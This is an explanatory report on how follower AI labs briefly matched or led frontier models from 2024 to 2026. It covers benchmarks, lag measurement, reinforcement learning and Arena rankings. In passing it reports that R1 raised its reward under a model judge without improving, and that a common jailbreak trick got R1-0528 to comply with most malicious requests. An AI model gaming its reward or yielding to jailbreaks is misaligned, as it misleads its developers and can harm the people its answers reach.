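# When Follower Labs Matched or Led the AI Frontier, 2024 to 2026

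## What it means to lead the frontier

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, with the right software, carry out work on a computer. Between 2024 and 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, built most of the best ones. Companies that usually trailed them, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Meta and xAI in the United States, occasionally tied or beat them on a well-known ranking. The most famous case was DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 shook the stock market. Whether any of these followers had really caught up depends on what it came first in, by how much and for how long.

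In this report, the frontier means the most capable models that the public can use on a given date. Models available only inside a company do not count. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. No public ranking could have included the model during those weeks.

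### Leaders, followers and open weights

A follower lab is a developer whose best model is usually behind the best public one. Chinese followers include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Meta and xAI were followers for most of the period. The Chinese followers generally work with much less computing power than the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined. But not every follower is behind for lack of computing power. By estimates that Epoch AI calls speculative, xAI trained Grok 4 with over seven times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher on Epoch's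 general index.

Many followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. The leaders keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that openness would protect privacy, improve safety through outside scrutiny and let outside developers improve the models. Baidu, another Chinese company, gave up its commitment to closed models after R1 and named DeepSeek as a reason. Followers probably also release weights because they give up less revenue by doing so, since they cannot charge as much as the company with the best model.

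These commitments have not been firm. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. "Open" and "follower" therefore describe overlapping but different groups. Most published measurements compare open models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between followers and leaders.

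### Three kinds of scoreboard

A lead means first place on a specific test or ranking on a specific date. It doesn't by itself show how a lab would do on other tests, and its significance depends on who chose the tests and who ran them.

Developers almost always release a model with a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The developer chooses the benchmarks, the settings and the rival models for comparison. Epoch AI warns that such scores might be cherry-picked, which a company can do without publishing a false figure. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, scaling01 counted 24 that involved images or agentic tasks (work in many steps with tools) and none that tested how well the model handles long documents. Ranking first in such a table shows that a model can do well on that benchmark under conditions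 its developer chose. The individual scores can often be reproduced. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, matched independent runs.

Composite indices combine several benchmarks into one number, and an outside body usually computes them. The best known is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 as a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests in which the model uses tools carry 70% of the weight, and tests whose contents are private carry 60%. The choice of weights is a matter of judgment. The company also replaces tests when they become too easy for models, so scores from different versions cannot be compared.

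The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them, rather than setting weights by hand. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index still depends partly on developers, because Epoch AI uses the scores they reported for 14 benchmarks, most of them old.

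First place on an index is better evidence of general strength than first place on one test, but because an index is an average, a model that is excellent in one field may still get a low ECI. A model's standing also depends on the age of the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 94.1 against 95.5, on benchmarks typical of that time. On the much harder tests of 2026, V3 only equals Claude 3 Opus, which is nearly ten months older. Analysts also disagree about what the indices measure. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a gauge of everyday usefulness and the ECI the better guide to general capability, while the newsletter Interconnects says the Artificial Analysis index may be "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier".

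Preference rankings have no answer key. On Arena, the largest, a visitor types a request, sees two answers from anonymous models and votes for the better one; the site turns the votes into ratings. First place shows that voters liked a model's answers best on the requests they brought. Votes also separate strong models poorly. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some benchmarks. This may partly explain why the investor Tunguz (2026) could describe open and closed models as about even on Arena for nearly a year after R1, while indices still showed open models months behind.

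### The length of a lead and the lag

A lead lasts from the day a model is first listed in first place to the day another lab's model is first listed above it. GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days from March 2023, but Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch, however, ends a model's lead when any model passes it, including one from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even though some increases are within the margin of error.

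The lag is the time between a leader first reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level:

lag = D − T

D is the release date of the follower's model, and T is the date when a leader's model first matched or exceeded its score. A lead and a long lag can coexist. Suppose, for example, that an index is the simple average of four tests.

| Model | Released | Web pages | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge | Index |
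|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's first model | 1 February | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Leader's second model | 1 June | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 72 |
| Follower's model | 1 July | 76 | 66 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

On 1 July the follower takes first place in building web pages, and its maker can truthfully advertise this. Its index score is 60, which the leader had reached on 1 February, so it lags by 150 days on the index. In coding it lags by 30 days, because no leader's model had scored 66 before June. In mathematics the lag is again 150 days, because the leader's first model had already scored above the follower's 46. If a leader's third model scores 79 for web pages on 20 July, the follower's lead will have lasted 19 days.

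Real lags also vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months behind on the general index in the first half of 2026, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was 52 days. By 3 December, with no better open model released, the best open weights were 93 days behind. All three figures are correct, but each should be quoted with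 its date.

The lag also depends on what counts as the same level. In Epoch's four-month average, an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's estimated score must be higher, the average becomes six months. Leading scores also rise in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. An analyst can measure the lag from the model just above, as the formula does, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through all the leading models' scores.

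### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags measure the time since the leaders reached the follower's current level, not the time the follower will take to match today's best model. In the example, the leader's second model scored 72 on 1 June, and on 1 July nobody can know when the follower will match it. If the follower does so on 1 December, the gap that opened in June will have lasted 183 days.

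*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, illustrates the ambiguity with o1-preview and R1. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Those 4.3 months can be counted as the gap in September, looking forward, or as the gap in January, looking back. The analysis assigns them to January because a forward-looking gap has no known length until it closes, and leaving out the gaps that are still open would make the latest forward-looking figures too small.

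The two can differ widely when a leader has just made a large jump. Looking back, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 lagged by four to five months, but that the trend of Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level about eleven months after its launch. The second number is a forecast, with a 90% band of nearly nine to more than fourteen months, and such forecasts have a mixed record. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a plot of the backward-looking gap to forecast that an open model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model scored 337 on a common scale and the best closed model scored 368.

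### Distillation and fast following

A follower can shorten its lag through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one. In the original, strict sense, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible output, which outside customers normally cannot see. In the looser sense now common, a lab sends many requests to a rival's model and trains its own to produce similar answers, or has the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. The number of examples need not be large. DeepSeek used about 800,000 from R1 to train smaller models. The best of these scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and the smallest scored 28.9%. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computation needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

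Fast following means reproducing a leader's methods without using its model's outputs. Methods spread as researchers read papers, change employers and talk to each other, and sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. After OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs had reasoning models of their own within months. Cloutier and colleagues see a recurring cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. Even a lab that knew the full method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. From outside, fast following is hard to distinguish from using the leader's outputs, because either can produce a model that resembles the leader's a few months later.

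### Harness, reasoning effort and token budget

A score on an agentic task measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and a way to keep track of its work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That 9.5-point difference would be enough to reverse many rankings.

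Later work suggests that chance accounts for a good part of such gaps. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run. No harness was best for every model, although one trailed by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model and led another by 14 with a DeepSeek model. Token use differed more reliably between harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A lead of two or three points from single runs is therefore weak evidence of a better model in any harness.

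Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons in writing before it answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, offers three levels. Higher levels usually cost more and often produce better scores, so a fair comparison has to state the level used. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model at its highest-scoring level.

The token budget is the cap on how much a model may read and write during a test, and a model that hits the cap fails tasks it might have finished. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch found that some of the companies hosting it allow fewer. Open-weight models are especially likely to have this problem, because many companies host them and not all do it well. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) similarly complain that the ECI and US government tests use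 simple harnesses and fixed budgets, which do not show what models can do in the tools they were trained to use. Brand believes that the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

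## Matching the leaders on exam-style reasoning tests

Followers first matched the leaders on competition mathematics, programming puzzles and multiple-choice science questions, where each question has one answer that a program can check. In 2024 this was partly because the leaders' scores on such tests had stopped rising quickly. From late 2024 the more important reason was that labs could also use questions of this kind for training, which at first produced large gains without human graders or enormous computing power. This training helped much less with work that is slow or hard to check, so a follower could equal the best model on an exam and still be well behind it on other tasks.

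### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, the leading public models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported nearly equal scores for the three on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama scored 88.6%, GPT-4o 88.7% and Claude 88.3%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama fell to third with 87.3%, behind Claude at 89.9% and GPT-4o at 89.1%. It was also third on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and on HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs. It came first only on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where it beat Claude by 0.6 points.

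Llama nearly tied with GPT-4o on figures that Meta chose. Cloutier and colleagues, who later ran most of their tests themselves, found a wider gap. On a scale where 100 is the best result of the period, they gave Llama 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. They explain that a follower could get so close because OpenAI had built GPT-4o and its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. OpenAI ended the near-tie on 12 September, 51 days after Llama's release, when it launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

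DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024, did better against the same two rivals. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported that V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with whole-number answers for strong high-school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude. Claude still led V3 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, by 65.0% to 59.1%, and on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, by 50.8% to 42.0%. GPT-4o also recalled more facts than V3.

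V3 therefore led these two models in mathematics and roughly matched them overall. But it did not lead the frontier in mathematics, even at release. DeepSeek claimed a new best only among "non-o1-like models", and OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, had already scored 79.2% on the same AIME problems. Some of V3's mathematical skill came from reasoning training, because DeepSeek had trained it on solutions written by an unreleased version of R1. When DeepSeek trained an older model on the same kind of data, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became almost twice as long.

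### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had learned only to continue text, and gave it no human solutions to imitate. It called the resulting model R1-Zero.

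The problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, each containing its reasoning and a final result. For math problems, a program compared the result with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, it ran the model's code on test cases. Answers that kept the reasoning in the required format received a further reward, but no reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

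The next step was to compare each answer with the other 15. If r is the reward for an answer, its advantage A is:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are right, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Right answers therefore get more weight when they are rare. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the training set has to contain problems that the model can solve some of the time.

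Training then changes the model's weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the 16 answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of a given answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Increasing the quantity makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which discourages large changes to the model based on one batch. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek repeated the cycle 10,400 times, with 32 problems each time.

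DeepSeek's researchers had published this procedure, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. The usual alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. This mattered to a company with few chips. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 processors about 198 hours.

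R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of clear, conversational reasoning, then about 800,000 more examples and further reinforcement learning, some of it aimed at producing answers users like. These stages added only two points on AIME. The score rose from 24.7% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to everyday requests, but fell from 75.8% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond.

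R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them shows where the method worked. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8%, about double V3's 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to the time needed to test a software repair, which had kept it from doing much reinforcement learning on such tasks. Training on writing was harder still, because no program can grade it. When DeepSeek used a model as the judge, R1 could learn to raise its reward without improving. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

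### R1 and o1

DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on another set of competition problems. OpenAI released the full o1 fifteen days later. DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights on 20 January 2025 and compared it with the December version of o1.

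| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
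| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

In these results, R1 roughly tied o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed it in science, code editing and factual knowledge. R1's lead on AIME was 0.6 percentage points on a 30-question exam, or less than a fifth of one question. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's published results, because it had difficulty getting access to o1 from mainland China.

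Some of the questions might have been in R1's training data. V3's base model was trained on text collected up to July 2024, several months after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question and took its mathematics training problems only from competitions before 2023, but it acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. An exam held after training is a better check. On a 15-question paper from the 2025 AIME, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0. On another recent contest, the AMC 12, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0. Memorized questions therefore cannot explain the tie in mathematics.

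R1's parity with the leading models was also short-lived. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 87% on AIME 2024 at its highest setting.

### Why the markets reacted

Nvidia, whose chips the leading labs use, lost about 17% of its market value on 27 January 2025. A tie with a rival's model on a few mathematics tests would not normally cause such a fall. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger thezvi attributes it to several things happening at once, above all a misunderstanding about cost.

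The misunderstanding began with V3, which DeepSeek said cost $5.576 million to train, based on 2.788 million hours of processor time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. The further training that turned V3's base model into R1 cost another $294,000, calculated the same way from processor time alone. R1 does seem to have been cheaper to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, but it also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

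DeepSeek's app added to the effect because it was free and showed the model's reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI had chosen to hide. R1 was the first reasoning model many users had seen, and thezvi thinks the novelty made it seem better than it was. R1 also came out just before a round of American releases, when the leaders' public models were at their oldest. Within two weeks it was clear that the American labs were still ahead. Investors who sold Nvidia stock also overlooked that running R1 required chips, often Nvidia's.

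The timing also helped DeepSeek technically, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small amount of computation produced a large improvement. DeepSeek deserves credit for working out the method quickly, although whether it also trained on OpenAI's outputs is disputed. But an investor who expected the gap to keep closing at that speed was assuming that the next gains would require as little computation.

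### What later tests of R1 found

Independent tests in mathematics broadly agreed with DeepSeek's. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, ran 30 models on four contests between January and May 2025. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces the results, in which R1 scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, not far from the 75% that DeepSeek had measured on one exam paper. But by then R1 no longer matched the leading models. It averaged 64.9% over the four contests, while o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April, averaged 87.6% and 87.4%. The gap was widest on the hardest contest, the Harvard-MIT tournament, where R1 scored 41.7% and o4-mini 82.5%.

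Cloutier and colleagues report that R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on a broader set of reasoning tests. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. R1 had matched several of o1-preview's individual scores after only about four months, so the lag is roughly twice as long on the broader set. Cloutier and colleagues also assert that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, but R1 could not use tools such as search engines, which ruled out much of the work that later models do.

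METR, a research organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested this weakness in June 2025. It ran DeepSeek's models on 131 tasks in software and AI research, with eight attempts per model on each task. From these results and a set of shorter tasks, it estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

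| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 4–18 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 11–40 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18–82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 9–35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14–51 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46–169 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13–64 |

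METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the frontier models of late 2024. The ranges are wide, and those of R1 and o1 overlap too much to show which was better. R1-0528, however, came out six weeks after o3 and had about a third of its time horizon, even though it had caught up with o1 on reasoning tests. METR spent only about a day adapting its harness to each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, so the DeepSeek models might have done somewhat better if it had spent longer.

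The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result that autumn. It ran R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against four American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every one. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

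CAISI measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of DeepSeek's own 49.2%. The figures may both be correct, because DeepSeek used Agentless, a harness that leads the model through a fixed series of steps. A model not trained to use tools would probably do worse in a harness that let it choose its own steps. The lower figure was the better guide for someone who wanted a model to repair software unaided.

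CAISI is not disinterested, since its mandate includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the Secretary of Commerce announced its results as evidence that "American AI dominates". But METR had no such mandate, and its results point the same way. Neither set of tests confirms or contradicts DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched o1 in mathematics, but both are evidence against any claim that DeepSeek had caught up in general.

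### Grok 4

On 9 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which took first place on the Intelligence Index run by the outside tester Artificial Analysis. It scored 73, three points more than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index was much narrower then than in 2026. It consisted of exam questions and programming problems, the kinds of task on which reinforcement learning most directly improves scores, and did not include long tasks that require tools.

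DeepSeek had run its reinforcement learning on 512 processors, while xAI had a cluster of about 200,000. xAI reported using as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for the model's initial training on text.

Despite all this hardware, Grok 4 held first place for only about four weeks. OpenAI took it back on 7 August with GPT-5, which probably had a much smaller training run. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. If so, xAI used more computing power to get what OpenAI got from better methods, and xAI's advantage would last only until a competitor applied its own methods at a larger scale. R1 and Grok 4 suggest that in 2025 a follower could reach the top of an exam-style ranking by copying a new method early or by spending heavily on it, though neither approach gave it a lead of more than a few weeks.

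### DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek returned to the top of the mathematics tests on 1 December 2025 with V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version of its V3.2 model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that Speciale was trained only on reasoning, with a relaxed penalty for long answers. Its rival was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two weeks earlier. The table gives each model's score and, in brackets, the average length of its answers in thousands of tokens.

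| Test | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0% (23) | 95.0% (15) |
| Harvard-MIT tournament, February 2025 | 99.2% (27) | 97.5% (16) |
| Harvard-MIT tournament, November 2025 | 94.4% (25) | 93.3% (15) |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 84.5% (45) | 83.3% (18) |
| LiveCodeBench | 88.7% (27) | 90.7% (13) |
| Codeforces rating | 2701 (77) | 2708 (22) |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% (16) | 91.9% (8) |
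| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.6% (35) | 37.7% (15) |

Speciale beat Gemini by one or two points on all four mathematics tests but trailed on every other test, including by six points in science and seven in expert knowledge. It also wrote between one and a half and three and a half times as much as Gemini. The standard V3.2, which DeepSeek had placed under stricter limits to reduce cost and response time, trailed Gemini on all eight tests.

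The most impressive results came from full competitions. DeepSeek reported that Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. The Olympiad requires proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training because a program could not mark them. For Speciale, it added training data and a reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, its earlier model for proofs. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve performance on a wider range of tasks than in January. Speciale also reached gold-medal level in the International Olympiad in Informatics, where its score would have placed it tenth, and solved 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 world final of the main university programming contest.

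DeepSeek reported all of these scores itself, but it also wrote that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening", and named too little computation after the initial training as one of the causes. Its narrow lead in mathematics lasted ten days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and reported a score of 100% on AIME 2025.

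## Leads decided by human votes

In July 2025, Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis' index but ranked third on Arena, the site where visitors vote on anonymous answers. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a summary of Arena's results by the bank MUFG, lists two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of it. Voters can reward an answer for being clear, friendly or long as well as for being right, so some followers did better with voters than on tests. Meta reached second place with a version of its model that it had tuned to please voters.

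### From votes to scores

Arena opened in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. The site picks the two models for each contest. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one answer, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

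Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes mostly agreed with those of experts. But the first 240,000 votes were on short exchanges, averaging 95 tokens per request and 1.3 turns per conversation, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A high score from such votes is weak evidence that a model can finish a long task.

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then:

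P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Arena looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then rescales them into scores. A model that is d points ahead of another has an expected win rate of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model is predicted to win 50% of votes against an opponent with the same score, 64% if it leads by 100 points, and 91% if it leads by 400. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score would not change any prediction.

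In the week that ended on 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on the overall text ranking with 1507 points and Kimi K3 was 12th with 1489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Leaving ties aside, an 18-point difference means that voters would be expected to choose Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3 about 52.6% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.045))).

Arena publishes an error range with each score, since a different sample of votes would give a slightly different result. Chiang and colleagues proposed that a model's rank be one plus the number of rivals whose whole range lies above its own. The table applies this rule to some of the September scores.

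| Model | Score | Range | Votes | Place by score | Place by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1502–1512 | 27,189 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 | 1493–1515 | 2,906 | 3 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 1499 | 1489–1509 | 3,240 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard setting | 1498 | 1495–1501 | 76,015 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 | 1485–1503 | 5,125 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1489 | 1484–1494 | 18,090 | 12 | 5 |

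Six of the top ten models tied for first under this rule, including one from Meta, a follower. Kimi K3 did not, because its range lies entirely below Fable 5's. The rule favors models with few votes, because their ranges are wide. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for first, but Opus 4.6 did not, despite scoring higher, because it had so many votes that its small deficit was statistically clear. "First on Arena" can therefore mean the highest score or a place in a large tie, and companies seldom explain which they mean.

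### Yi-Lightning and Grok 3

Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, entered the ranking in sixth place on 16 October 2024. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) gives its score as 1287, two points above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. Yi-Lightning ranked second in Chinese and third in mathematics. It never led the overall ranking, but it matched a five-month-old model that many people still used.

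xAI did take first place. On 18 February 2025, Arena announced that an early version of Grok 3, which it had tested under the code name "chocolate", was first in every category, as the Latin Times reported. Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025) gives its score as 1402. It was the first model above 1400, though the number has no special meaning on a scale where only differences count. The previous leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 1385, according to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*. Voters would therefore have preferred Grok 3 about 52% of the time.

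xAI had the top of the ranking to itself for 14 days. On 4 March, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a version of Grok 3 both reached first place within the same day. Google had overtaken both by early April with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 May, an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1446 points, while Grok 3 had 1399 and shared second place with two OpenAI models.

Those May scores come from *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on a model that was among the top seven. The model scored 1356, higher than OpenAI's o4-mini, which was one of the best models on that spring's mathematics contests. It came first among voters writing in Chinese, French and Spanish. But it was 90 points behind the leader, Gemini, which gives it an expected win rate of only 37% against Gemini.

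### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in early April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, praised its value for money and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is a rating system from chess, and its name is commonly used for such scores. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

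Arena's voters had rated a different version of Maverick from the one that people could download. Meta had labeled the rated version experimental, but many users assumed that the score belonged to the public release. When they tried the released version, they noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version to the ranking.

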